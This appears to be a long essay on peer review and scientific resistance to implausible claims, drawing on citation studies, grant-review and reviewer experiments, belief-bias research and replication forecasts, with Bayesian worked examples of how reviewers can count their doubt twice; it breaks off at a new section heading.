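Historians write about people like Semmelweis and Heegner because their stories are memorable. Journals and funding agencies make thousands of less memorable decisions every year, and researchers have used their records to study how often and why reviewers reject good work. The records show what reviewers rejected and what later became of it, but seldom whether the work was correct or whether reviewers rejected it because they found it implausible.

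### Barber's list and the Nobel laureates

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber listed reasons why scientists resist discoveries. One is specialisation, which may have slowed the acceptance of Marshall's claim about ulcers. A discovery may also contradict theories that scientists hold, rely on methods they distrust or offend their religious ideas. Its author may have low professional standing. Rival schools oppose each other's work, and older scientists resist younger ones. Barber thought that botanists neglected Gregor Mendel's work on heredity partly because they saw no place for mathematics in botany. As an example of the effect of standing, he told how a committee of the British Association rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that had lost its author's name. The committee took the author for a crank, but found merit in the paper once it learned who he was. Barber's examples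 are all discoveries that proved correct. They show that scientists sometimes resist discoveries for these reasons, but they don't measure how often.

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews for laureates' accounts of resistance to their work. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries had met scepticism from other scientists and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees. Many of the rejections he describes had little to do with disbelief. In 1937 *Nature* told Hans Krebs that it had enough letters for seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold his report on the citric acid cycle until it had room. A referee found the first paper on the scanning tunnelling microscope "not interesting enough". A biochemistry journal rejected Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins as too physical. According to Inquirer's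 *Not so fast*, *Nature* rejected a 1992 paper by Peter Ratcliffe, who won the prize 27 years later, as better suited to a more specialised journal.

Other reviewers did think the claim was false or the plan hopeless. A referee of the paper on superfluid helium-3 argued that the system could not do what the authors suggested. In 1980 reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rejected Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. He did the work anyway, and when he reapplied in 1984 with good evidence that it was possible, the same committee's reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

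Campanario accepts that some rejections were justified. A referee found real mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, and Macfarlane Burnet collected more data after an editor told him his ideas about antibodies lacked experimental support. Campanario also says his sample is not systematic. It has no comparison group of people who met the same resistance and were wrong.

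For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, Campanario and Martin (2004) contacted dozens of scientists who may belong in that group. All were well qualified and disputed relativity, the big bang or other established theories. Several had been professors at good universities, and one had headed a branch of the US Naval Observatory. Like the laureates, the scientists complained of trouble with funding and publication. Campanario and Martin acknowledge that most such challenges are judged wrong. They think the practical problem is a shortage of attention, because even a sympathetic scientist must take hours or days away from research to examine somebody else's theory.

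Not all laureates complain about resistance to new ideas. Joshua Lederberg, who won the Nobel Prize at 33 for his work on bacterial genetics, replied to Campanario in a letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery* (2004). He called resistance "indispensable" and thought peer review worked "pretty well", provided that innovative work could appear somewhere and a single sceptic could not veto a grant. He also questioned a standard example of resistance, Barbara McClintock's discovery of genes that move. He thought nobody had doubted her data, but that her brilliant interpretations were mixed with unproductive speculation. His own discoveries had been easy for other laboratories to repeat.

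### What good journals turn away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* or *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them, and 757 of the others appeared elsewhere. Manuscripts that the editors rejected without review later drew fewer citations than those sent to reviewers, so the editors sorted reasonably well on average. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

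The journals published only about one in 13 of the manuscripts that eventually appeared anywhere, so editors choosing at random would have missed all 14 of the top papers about a third of the time. But editors who were three times as likely to accept a future top paper as an average one would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time. The editors probably weren't biased against the most successful papers, but they don't seem to have been good at spotting them. Some of the rejections may also have been sensible, since a journal for practising doctors has little use for an excellent laboratory study.

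A larger survey produced results more favourable to editors. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where else they had submitted their published ecology papers, and received 10,580 usable answers. They defined a high-impact paper as one in the top tenth for citations in the journal that published it. Editors were only 23% as likely to reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one before review, and 41% as likely after review. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

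The 3.8% makes the editors' judgement look better than it was, because most rejected papers ended up in less prominent journals, where fewer people would see and cite them. Only 24% of the authors replied to the survey. More seriously, it covers only papers that were eventually published. If an author gave up on a true but unwelcome claim, as Lykoudis may have done with his ulcer treatment, the claim could not appear in the data. The records of *The Lancet* and its rivals do at least include the 189 manuscripts in Siler and colleagues' sample that vanished or changed beyond recognition, but nobody knows how many of those should have been accepted.

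Citations partly reflect where a paper appears, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers predict a paper's citations or cause them. Economists often post drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, could also track citations to papers that four leading economics journals had rejected. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, reports that reviewers' recommendations predicted which papers would be among the most cited 2%. Among the rejected papers, those with better reviews were also cited more, which the prestige of the journals that rejected them cannot explain.

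Danielle Li and Leila Agha found a similar pattern in 2015 among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains that reviewers' scores might add no information beyond an applicant's record. Li and Agha therefore adjusted for applicants' records, and found that a score one standard deviation worse was still associated with about 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. They had no data on rejected applications, so they could measure how well reviewers ranked the funded projects but not how many good projects reviewers had rejected.

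### Whether reviewers dislike novelty

Reviewers might judge ordinary work well and still mark down unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it. A librarian gave each proposal standard medical keywords, and its novelty score was the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles.

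Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, the author's record and the form of the proposal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

This is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal, but they could not randomise how novel a proposal was. They had the necessary background data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Without controls, the estimated penalty for novelty was only 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that an omitted factor probably did not cause the penalty, because the estimate grew as they added controls. That is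 reasonable, but a result that depends so heavily on controls needs repeating with more proposals. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

Disbelief may not have caused the penalty. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, which summarises a 2012 version of the study, reviewers' doubts about whether novel proposals were feasible could explain only a minority of the penalty.

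Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2022. They examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals, and rated a manuscript as more novel if its reference list combined journals in more unusual ways. The most novel fifth had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel manuscripts even among those with similar reviews. But manuscripts whose references were mostly conventional had a larger advantage, of 16.3 points. A manuscript could have both advantages if it added a few unusual combinations to otherwise familiar references. The main weakness is that scientists choose what to submit, so those with very strange results may not have sent them to *Cell*.

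The two studies measured novelty differently, so they may not conflict. It may also matter that journal reviewers see results, while grant reviewers have to predict them. Capecchi's committee changed its mind once he had results. A 2025 working paper by Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt offers some evidence against this explanation. They studied renewal decisions for more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk-taking in four ways, such as whether the investigator had moved away from earlier work. On all four measures, riskier grants were less likely to be renewed, even though reviewers of a renewal can see what the first grant produced. They adjusted for the investigator's record and institution, but they could not randomise risk, and some risky projects lose their funding because they failed.

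The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* let academy members choose the referees for their own papers. David Rand and Thomas Pfeiffer found that these papers drew fewer citations on average than ordinary submissions, but that the most-cited tenth drew more than the most-cited tenth of ordinary submissions. According to The Scientist, they suggest that lenient review may let in weaker papers while helping members publish work that challenges accepted ideas. A looser criterion for acceptance would have this effect, but the comparison can't isolate it, because academy members are eminent and their best papers might have done well under any system.

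### Recognition that comes late

Publication does not guarantee attention. In a 2017 paper, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles from 2001 in all scientific fields. They called an article novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 11% of articles cited such a pair. They report that highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the first few years, but more likely to be there after about 15 years. The extra citations came from other fields, and the articles' home fields did not cite them significantly more than other work.

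This fits Barber's idea that specialists resist unfamiliar work, but it also fits the explanation that news takes time to reach other fields. The measure of novelty also partly selected for success, because Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if later articles reused it within three years. They did this to exclude meaningless pairings, but it also excluded some ideas that nobody took up.

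Qing Ke and colleagues looked in 2015 for "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then suddenly become popular. They analysed 22 million papers and gave each a score B:

B = sum over years of [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of citations in year t after publication, and ℓ(t) is the height in that year of a straight line drawn from the paper's first-year citations to its peak. The sum runs from publication to the peak year. A paper whose citations follow the line has B = 0. If a paper gets no citations in its year of publication or the next nine years, then peaks at 20 in year ten, the line rises by two a year and B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range, with no sharp division between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

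Some papers are rarely cited for decades and then become popular, but few of the best-known examples seem to be claims that experts disbelieved. A 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide had always worked, but few people needed it until half a century later, when physicists wanted to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a paper arguing that quantum mechanics was incomplete. It was rarely cited for a long time, but physicists had not overlooked it, since Niels Bohr replied within months. Citation records also can't be used to tell a true claim that nobody has yet rediscovered from a worthless one.

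### What citations and novelty scores leave out

These studies mostly count citations because nobody can check the truth of thousands of papers. But researchers cite papers to use their methods, to criticise them or just to show that a subject is popular. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and general science whose main findings other teams had tried to replicate. Papers that failed to replicate had been cited more than papers that replicated. Only about 12% of the articles that cited a paper after its failed replication acknowledged the failure. Editors who always chose the papers that would be cited most could therefore still publish many false claims.

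Novelty scores are no better as a measure of implausibility. A paper that applies a statistical method from economics to fish stocks may cite a combination of journals that no paper has cited before and still reach a conclusion that surprises no one. The claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light was among the least plausible in recent physics, but a paper reporting it could cite the same literature on neutrinos and timing as many other papers. To measure implausibility, researchers would have to ask reviewers, before they read the evidence, how likely they thought a claim was to be true, and none of these studies did that.

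### Which of Barber's causes the data support

The best evidence is for the effect of an author's professional standing. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked several hundred researchers to review the same finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The experiment used only one paper, but the difference is large, and the paper's quality cannot explain it.

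Real submissions show a gap in the same direction. Sam Zhang, Aaron Clauset and colleagues analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2015 to 2020. The University of Vermont reports that the journals accepted 11.6% of manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% from the least prestigious. Acceptance rates for men and women differed much less, at 6.4% and 5.3%, according to CORDIS's *The truth about getting published in science*. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the quality of the manuscripts and warn against reading the gaps as proof of bias. But authors from elite institutions faced more rejections once their papers were sent out for review, as one would expect if editors had given them the benefit of the doubt. In economics, however, Card and DellaVigna found that papers by well-published authors drew more citations than others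 with equally good reviews. Either referees held these authors to a higher standard, or famous names attract citations.

Barber's point about specialisation needs revision. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than those furthest from it. They assigned proposals to reviewers at random, so this result is much firmer than the novelty penalty. Harshness increased only gradually with closeness, whereas experts protecting their territory would be expected to score their nearest competitors especially harshly. Harshness also did not vary significantly with the reviewer's seniority. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts simply see more faults. If so, a specialist's low score is informative but not comparable with an outsider's higher one.

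The influence of schools is visible after a leader dies. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their research areas with similar areas whose leaders lived. The leaders' collaborators published less in the area afterwards. Other scientists published roughly 8% more, and their additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so most had probably not blocked newcomers directly. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge leaders in their own areas. Azoulay and colleagues could not show that the new ideas were true, or that anybody had rejected them before, since most of the newcomers had not tried to enter the area earlier.

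This study concerns dominance more than age, though it is often cited in support of the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents die. In 1978 David Hull and colleagues tested the effect of age directly by recording when 67 British scientists accepted Darwin's claim that species evolve. Those who still rejected it ten years after *On the Origin of Species* were older on average, but among those who had accepted it, age explained less than a tenth of the differences in how quickly they accepted it.

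None of these records tests the effect of religious ideas, and they show distrust of unfamiliar methods only indirectly, in complaints like the one about Tiselius's physics. They also can't test Barber's first cause, that scientists reject what contradicts their theories, because a journal's files don't record what its reviewers believed. To test that, researchers have to send reviewers versions of the same manuscript that differ only in their results.

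## Experiments on individual judgement

Psychologists have used logic puzzles since the 1920s to study belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Language models have more recently shown a similar bias. Because the puzzles have right answers, researchers can tell whether beliefs make judgements less accurate. They can't tell this when reviewers give a manuscript lower marks because its results contradict the reviewers' theory, as nobody knows what the right mark was.

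### Belief bias

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most of them read short passages of prose and had to say whether a conclusion followed, on the assumption that everything in the passage was true. One passage contained two premises that amount to this:

No addictive things are cheap.

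Some cigarettes are cheap.

In the first experiment, only 46% of students accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, while 92% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everybody knows this is true. Both premises could be true in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

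The acceptance rates that psychologists usually quote cover all three experiments. Weighting each experiment by its number of students reproduces them to within about a point. If we treat accepting a valid argument as a hit and accepting an invalid one as a false alarm, we can also calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c):

| Conclusion | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid | d′ | c |
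|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 1.43 | 0.57 |

The students applied a much higher criterion before accepting unbelievable conclusions. On this measure, they were also about twice as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusion. This suggests that disbelief makes people check the argument, which would be encouraging for anyone defending an implausible truth.

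Evans and colleagues considered that explanation but found little support for it when students thought aloud. About a quarter of the students reasoned from the premises to the conclusion, and they did so equally often whether or not they believed the conclusion. Students who reasoned this way were less swayed by belief. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 30% of them wrongly rejected the argument, compared with 70% of the students who talked only about the conclusion.

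In 2010 Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit objected that the apparent gain in accuracy might not exist. Most researchers had subtracted the percentages, which gives a gap of 18 points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones. This treats a rise from 10% to 28% as the same improvement as a rise from 71% to 89%, but under signal detection theory the two need not be equal. d′ avoids this problem but assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If valid arguments leave more varied impressions than invalid ones, d′ comes out too low for a lenient judge and too high for a strict one. The students were lenient with believable conclusions and strict with unbelievable ones, so this error would produce the difference in the table.

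The four acceptance rates alone cannot show whether believability affects people's accuracy or only their readiness to accept an argument. Suppose the curve for valid arguments is 1.7 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones and its mean is about 1.5 standard deviations higher. A person whose ability stayed fixed at that level would produce all four rates just by changing the criterion. Dubé and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each answer, which shows how hits and false alarms change together over a range of criteria. They concluded that believability affects people's readiness to accept an argument but not their accuracy.

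A later reanalysis supports the conclusion more than the reason for it. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with confidence ratings from 993 people. Average sensitivity was essentially the same for believable conclusions (0.62) and unbelievable ones (0.67). However, the two bell curves were about equally wide once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between puzzles. Pooling everybody's answers can produce unequal curves as a by-product. The formula for d′ is therefore usable, but it can mislead when applied to pooled rates like those in the table, so the doubling of sensitivity from 0.67 to 1.43 may not be real.

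Belief may still change accuracy under some conditions. *The SDT model of belief bias*, by Trippas, Handley and Verde, reports an effect on accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people had to pick the valid one of two arguments, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not help them. Believability affected their accuracy only when they could see just one set of premises at a time, and they then judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favour the simpler account, in which believability changes only how readily people call an argument valid.

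Saying that people apply a stricter "criterion" to unbelievable conclusions slightly overstates what the data show. Trippas and colleagues point out that the data would look the same if people held every argument to one standard but an unbelievable conclusion made all arguments for it feel weaker. The difference matters for correcting the bias, because someone who knowingly applies a stricter standard can decide to relax it, while someone who finds the argument weak may think she is already being fair.

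### Counterintuitive facts and repeated falsehoods

Students who judge syllogisms are told to ignore what they know. Andrew Shtulman, a psychologist at Occidental College in Los Angeles, studied people who were supposed to use what they knew, on scientific facts that conflict with intuition. In 2012 he and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 students to judge 200 statements as quickly as they could. The statements came in sets of four, such as these about matter:

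| Statement | Intuition | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks are composed of matter | True | True |
| Numbers are composed of matter | False | False |
| Fire is composed of matter | True | False |
| Air is composed of matter | False | True |

Shtulman and Valcarcel found that students judging statements as true or false were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed, in subjects ranging from astronomy to genetics. The statements included intuitive falsehoods as well as counterintuitive truths, so a general habit of answering "false" cannot explain the result. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning a scientific theory suppresses the earlier intuition but does not replace it.

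Long experience does not seem to remove the conflict between intuition and scientific knowledge. In 2016, Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington compared 104 young adults with 48 older ones, some of them professional scientists. The older adults were more accurate, but both age groups took longer to judge counterintuitive statements than intuitive ones, and so did the scientists. In 2009, Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found a similar effect in biology professors, who were slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

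A scientist who takes a fraction of a second longer to agree that air is matter has still answered correctly. These experiments also test facts that the participants learned years ago, not new claims. They are relevant to new claims mainly because they show that a claim can still feel implausible to someone who knows it is true, which makes the feeling a poor guide to whether the evidence is good enough. The feeling may also lead to errors when people are rushed. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues reported in 2013 that physical scientists accepted more false explanations that gave nature a purpose when they had only a few seconds to answer. One such explanation was that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

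Hundreds of experiments have found that people rate a statement as more true if they have come across it before, even without new evidence. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Repetition raises belief even in claims that contradict common knowledge, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, although psychologists long assumed that it worked only on statements people were unsure about.

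Repetition makes blatantly false claims only very slightly more believable. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, showed 232 Americans eight statements such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" five times each. The participants then rated these and eight new statements of the same kind on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). The average rating was −43.6 for new statements and −41.2 for repeated ones. Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher, and 28% rated them lower, though with eight statements of each kind some of that variation must be noise. Earlier experiments had missed the effect, perhaps because they used a single repetition and coarser scales.

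Repetition also seems to make a claim more believable only when the whole claim is repeated. False claims often contain a familiar truth, and McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested whether this makes them more believable. In three experiments, people who had read one fact about a subject, such as the Nile, were no more willing to accept a new claim about that subject than a completely unfamiliar claim.

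True and false statements can both be familiar, so there is no reason to expect familiarity to improve sensitivity, the ability to tell them apart. It should act more like a looser criterion, making people more willing to accept implausible statements, true and false equally. Repeats from one source are also not independent evidence, so the participants who barely changed their minds about elephants responded roughly as they should have.

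### Reviewers who saw different results

In 1977, the American psychologist Michael Mahoney ran the first well-known experimental test of Barber's suggestion that scientists resist what contradicts their theories. He sent versions of a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding people for an activity destroys their interest in it, a question on which behaviourists had firm views. The method section was the same in every version that included one, but some versions had results that supported the behaviourist position and others had results that contradicted it.

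On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method at about 4.2 on average when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. Mahoney had also accidentally left a small mistake in the manuscript. About 71% of the reviewers with unwelcome results noticed it, compared with 25% of those with welcome ones. The groups had only about 15 people each, and Mahoney inferred his reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for. Agreement between reviewers of the same version was also poor.

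A larger experiment found a similar pattern, although it compared a positive result with a null one rather than two theories. In 2010 Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues had more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals assess an invented trial comparing longer and shorter antibiotic treatment. In one version the longer treatment worked better, and in the other it made no difference. Reviewers recommended publication for 97% of the positive manuscripts and 80% of the null ones. They rated the identical method section 8.2 out of 10 in the positive version and 7.5 in the null version, where they also found about twice as many of the errors deliberately placed in the manuscript.

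Jonathan Koehler (1993) addressed the problem of inferred beliefs with two experiments. In the first, he gave about 300 advanced science students background information that led them to believe one side or the other of made-up scientific questions. They then rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more highly than studies that disagreed. Because Koehler had created the beliefs, he could conclude that they caused the difference. In the second, he sent reports on extrasensory perception to parapsychologists, who study such claims sympathetically, and to scientists known to be sceptical. Both groups preferred the reports that agreed with them, and the sceptics' preference was stronger.

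The experiment closest to the subject of implausible claims tested how reviewers assessed a report of an implausible treatment. Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow (2000) wrote two versions of a short report of a trial in obese women. The data were identical, but one version said that the women had taken a conventional appetite suppressant and the other that they had taken a homoeopathic remedy. The researchers sent one version to each of 398 reviewers, who did not know about the experiment, and received 141 usable assessments.

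Reviewers had about three times the odds of rating the conventional version favourably for importance, but the confidence interval ran from barely above 1 to more than 8. On a separate percentage scale, the median was 67% for the conventional treatment and 57% for the homoeopathic one, with a wide spread in both groups. Resch and colleagues thought the bias was real but probably too small to prevent a sound paper from being published. Nearly two thirds of the reviewers gave no usable answer, and those who dislike homoeopathy most may have declined to review the paper, in which case the true difference would be larger.

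### When a belief may affect the evidence

Some of the behaviour in these experiments is defensible, although Mahoney called his result a prejudice and most people who cite the experiments treat them as evidence of irrationality. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so someone who is sure of the premises and knows the conclusion is false can reject the argument without finding the flaw. Mathematicians do this when somebody presents a proof that 1 equals 2. This defence doesn't cover the Plymouth students, because they were told to assume premises that may well have been false, and half the unbelievable conclusions followed from those premises. Still, they were applying a habit that works well elsewhere. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues go further in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, arguing that theories of reasoning with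 uncertain beliefs do not need the contrast between logic and belief.

Koehler defended scientists in a similar way, arguing that if good studies reach the truth more often than bad ones, a result that is probably false is evidence that the study was flawed. The same reasoning would justify the king of Siam in lowering his opinion of the ambassador.

Suppose a reviewer gives a claim a 1% chance of being true. After reading the method section of a study testing it, she thinks the study has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer 95% of the time, and an unsound one is right half the time. If the study supports the claim, she should lower her probability that it was sound from 80% to 32%. If it contradicts the claim, she should raise it to 88%. Two reviewers who share these beliefs and read the same method section would therefore be right to rate the study very differently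 if they were shown opposite results.

The reviewer makes a mistake if she then uses the lower rating to decide how far the study should change her mind. Her estimate that the study is sound fell to 32% because she doubted the claim, so combining it with her 1% prior counts the same doubt twice. The correct calculation uses her estimate from before she saw the result, which was 80%. This gives the study a likelihood ratio of about 6.1, which should raise her belief in the claim from 1% to about 6%. With the lower rating, the ratio is only 1.8, and her belief rises to about 2%.

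That looks like a minor error, but it grows if she repeats it with each new study:

| Independent studies that support the claim | Correct belief | Belief if she counts her doubt twice each time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 2% |
| Two | 28% | 3% |
| Three | 70% | 7% |

Three good studies might be enough to make a claim probably true, but a reader who updates too little on each one can still think it is almost certainly false. She would describe herself as open to evidence, and she does move in the right direction every time. This is more worrying than a low prior, because a low prior matters less as results accumulate, while her underreaction to each result leaves her view almost unchanged.

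Double counting can even make mixed evidence strengthen a belief. If two such studies reach opposite results, they cancel exactly and the reviewer should stay at 1%, even though she rightly thinks the study supporting the claim is less likely to have been sound. If she uses her revised ratings of soundness as weights, the study against the claim has a ratio of 8.7 against it and the other has a ratio of only 1.8 in its favour, so she drops to 0.2%.

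In an experiment published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of capital punishment, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Half the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each group found the study it agreed with more convincing, even though the researchers varied which study used which method, and each group said it now held its view more strongly. Lord and colleagues did not fault the students for putting more trust in the study they agreed with, but for then using these biased ratings as further support for the belief that had produced them. However, the students reported the change in their views themselves, which is weaker evidence than measuring their views before and after they read the studies.

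The defence also does not cover everything that some of the reviewers did. A surprising result is evidence of hidden faults, such as a mislabelled sample or invented data, but it gives a reader no information about the sample size or the random assignment, which she can see for herself. Mahoney and Emerson both asked for ratings of a method section that reviewers had in front of them, so reviewers who answered the question as asked should have given both versions the same score. Some may have been rating the study as a whole.

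The size of the effect should also depend on how well founded the belief is. If the reviewer in the example had given the claim a 30% chance instead of 1%, the two possible results should leave her 72% and 84% sure that the study was sound, a small gap. Behaviourists in 1977 were arguing with other psychologists about an open question, so they had little reason to be as sure as their ratings suggest. Reviewers of a homoeopathic remedy have more reason to be sure, because many such remedies are so dilute that they contain none of the original substance. Koehler's sceptics could claim similarly good grounds for doubting extrasensory perception, so the stronger effect they showed does not make them the less rational group.

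It is harder to excuse reviewers for checking papers unevenly than for trusting them unevenly. Reviewers were right to take into account the real mistakes they noticed in unwelcome papers. But a reviewer who checks unwelcome papers closely and skims the others will find more faults in the unwelcome ones even if both are equally bad. It can make sense to check a suspicious paper more closely, as long as the reviewer remembers that finding no faults in a paper she skimmed is very weak evidence that it is sound.

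Even if everyone involved reasons correctly, a referee and an editor can also penalise a study twice for the same doubt. This happens when the referee gives the study a lower score because its result is implausible, and the editor then discounts it for the same reason. Some journals now avoid this with registered reports, in which referees judge the question and the method before anyone has collected the data. These referees can't use the result to infer hidden faults in the study, but readers can do so later from their own priors.

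## Forecasts of research results by experts, the public and AI

Registered reports hide the results from referees, but readers of the finished study still weigh it against what they already believed. Researchers can test how accurate these beliefs are by asking people to predict results before seeing them. Recording the predictions in advance avoids the hindsight bias that Fischhoff demonstrated. Forecasts also cover dull results, which histories of famous discoveries leave out.

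Forecasters can predict a result that already exists, as long as they don't know it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) report that they ran an experiment first but did not look at the full results until 208 experts had sent in their forecasts. DellaVigna later led the creation of the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies. The Sloan Foundation (2019), which funded the work, argued that judging what an experiment has added to knowledge also requires knowing what scholars expected it to find.

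### Whether surprise is a sign of error

The best evidence on whether surprising results are more often wrong comes from psychology. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials when it could get them. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Only 36% of the replications did. The more surprising results were less likely to replicate, according to the British magazine *The Psychologist*, but surprise was not strong evidence of error. The correlation was about −0.24, which is roughly what one would see if 48% of the less surprising half replicated and 24% of the more surprising half did.

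Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. If a study detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, a positive result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 94%, but from 10% to only 64%.

But low priors may not be the whole explanation. Studies with weaker original evidence also failed more often, and editors may accept weaker evidence for a result that will attract attention. A failed replication also doesn't prove a claim false, since a new study can miss a real effect. When the Collaboration combined the original and new data, assuming the original results were unbiased, 68% of the effects were statistically significant.

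Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested whether people can use plausibility alone to predict which findings replicate. They described 27 well-known findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology and asked which had replicated. Participants were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes their conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate.

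These percentages are only a little better than chance. If the participants were equally good at spotting successes and failures, one person's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, or about 2 if that person saw the information on evidence. For a finding with an even chance of replicating, a single layperson's verdict that it is implausible would lower that chance to 41%, or to 33% with the information on evidence. A drop of that size might justify repeating the study but is a poor reason to dismiss it.

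Prediction markets combine many such judgements. In one market, researchers traded shares in 21 social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* that other teams were repeating. A final price of 87 cents meant that the traders collectively gave a study an 87% chance of replicating. According to a news article reposted by The Living Library, they expected 63% of the studies to replicate, and 62% did. A trader who gave every study a 62% chance would have matched the overall rate too, but the market also gave higher odds to the 13 studies that replicated than to the eight that did not. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?*, the replications had high statistical power and almost always used the original materials, so the failures are hard to attribute to poor replications.

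Other forecasts of replication have been too optimistic. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on an earlier prediction market covering 41 psychology studies. Market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of the studies, if a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that a study would replicate. But traders expected about 55% to replicate, and only 39% did. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) finds that behavioural scientists overestimate how often published psychology replicates and how well interventions work. Neither result suggests that researchers are too reluctant to believe surprising claims.

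### A good average forecast with a large miss

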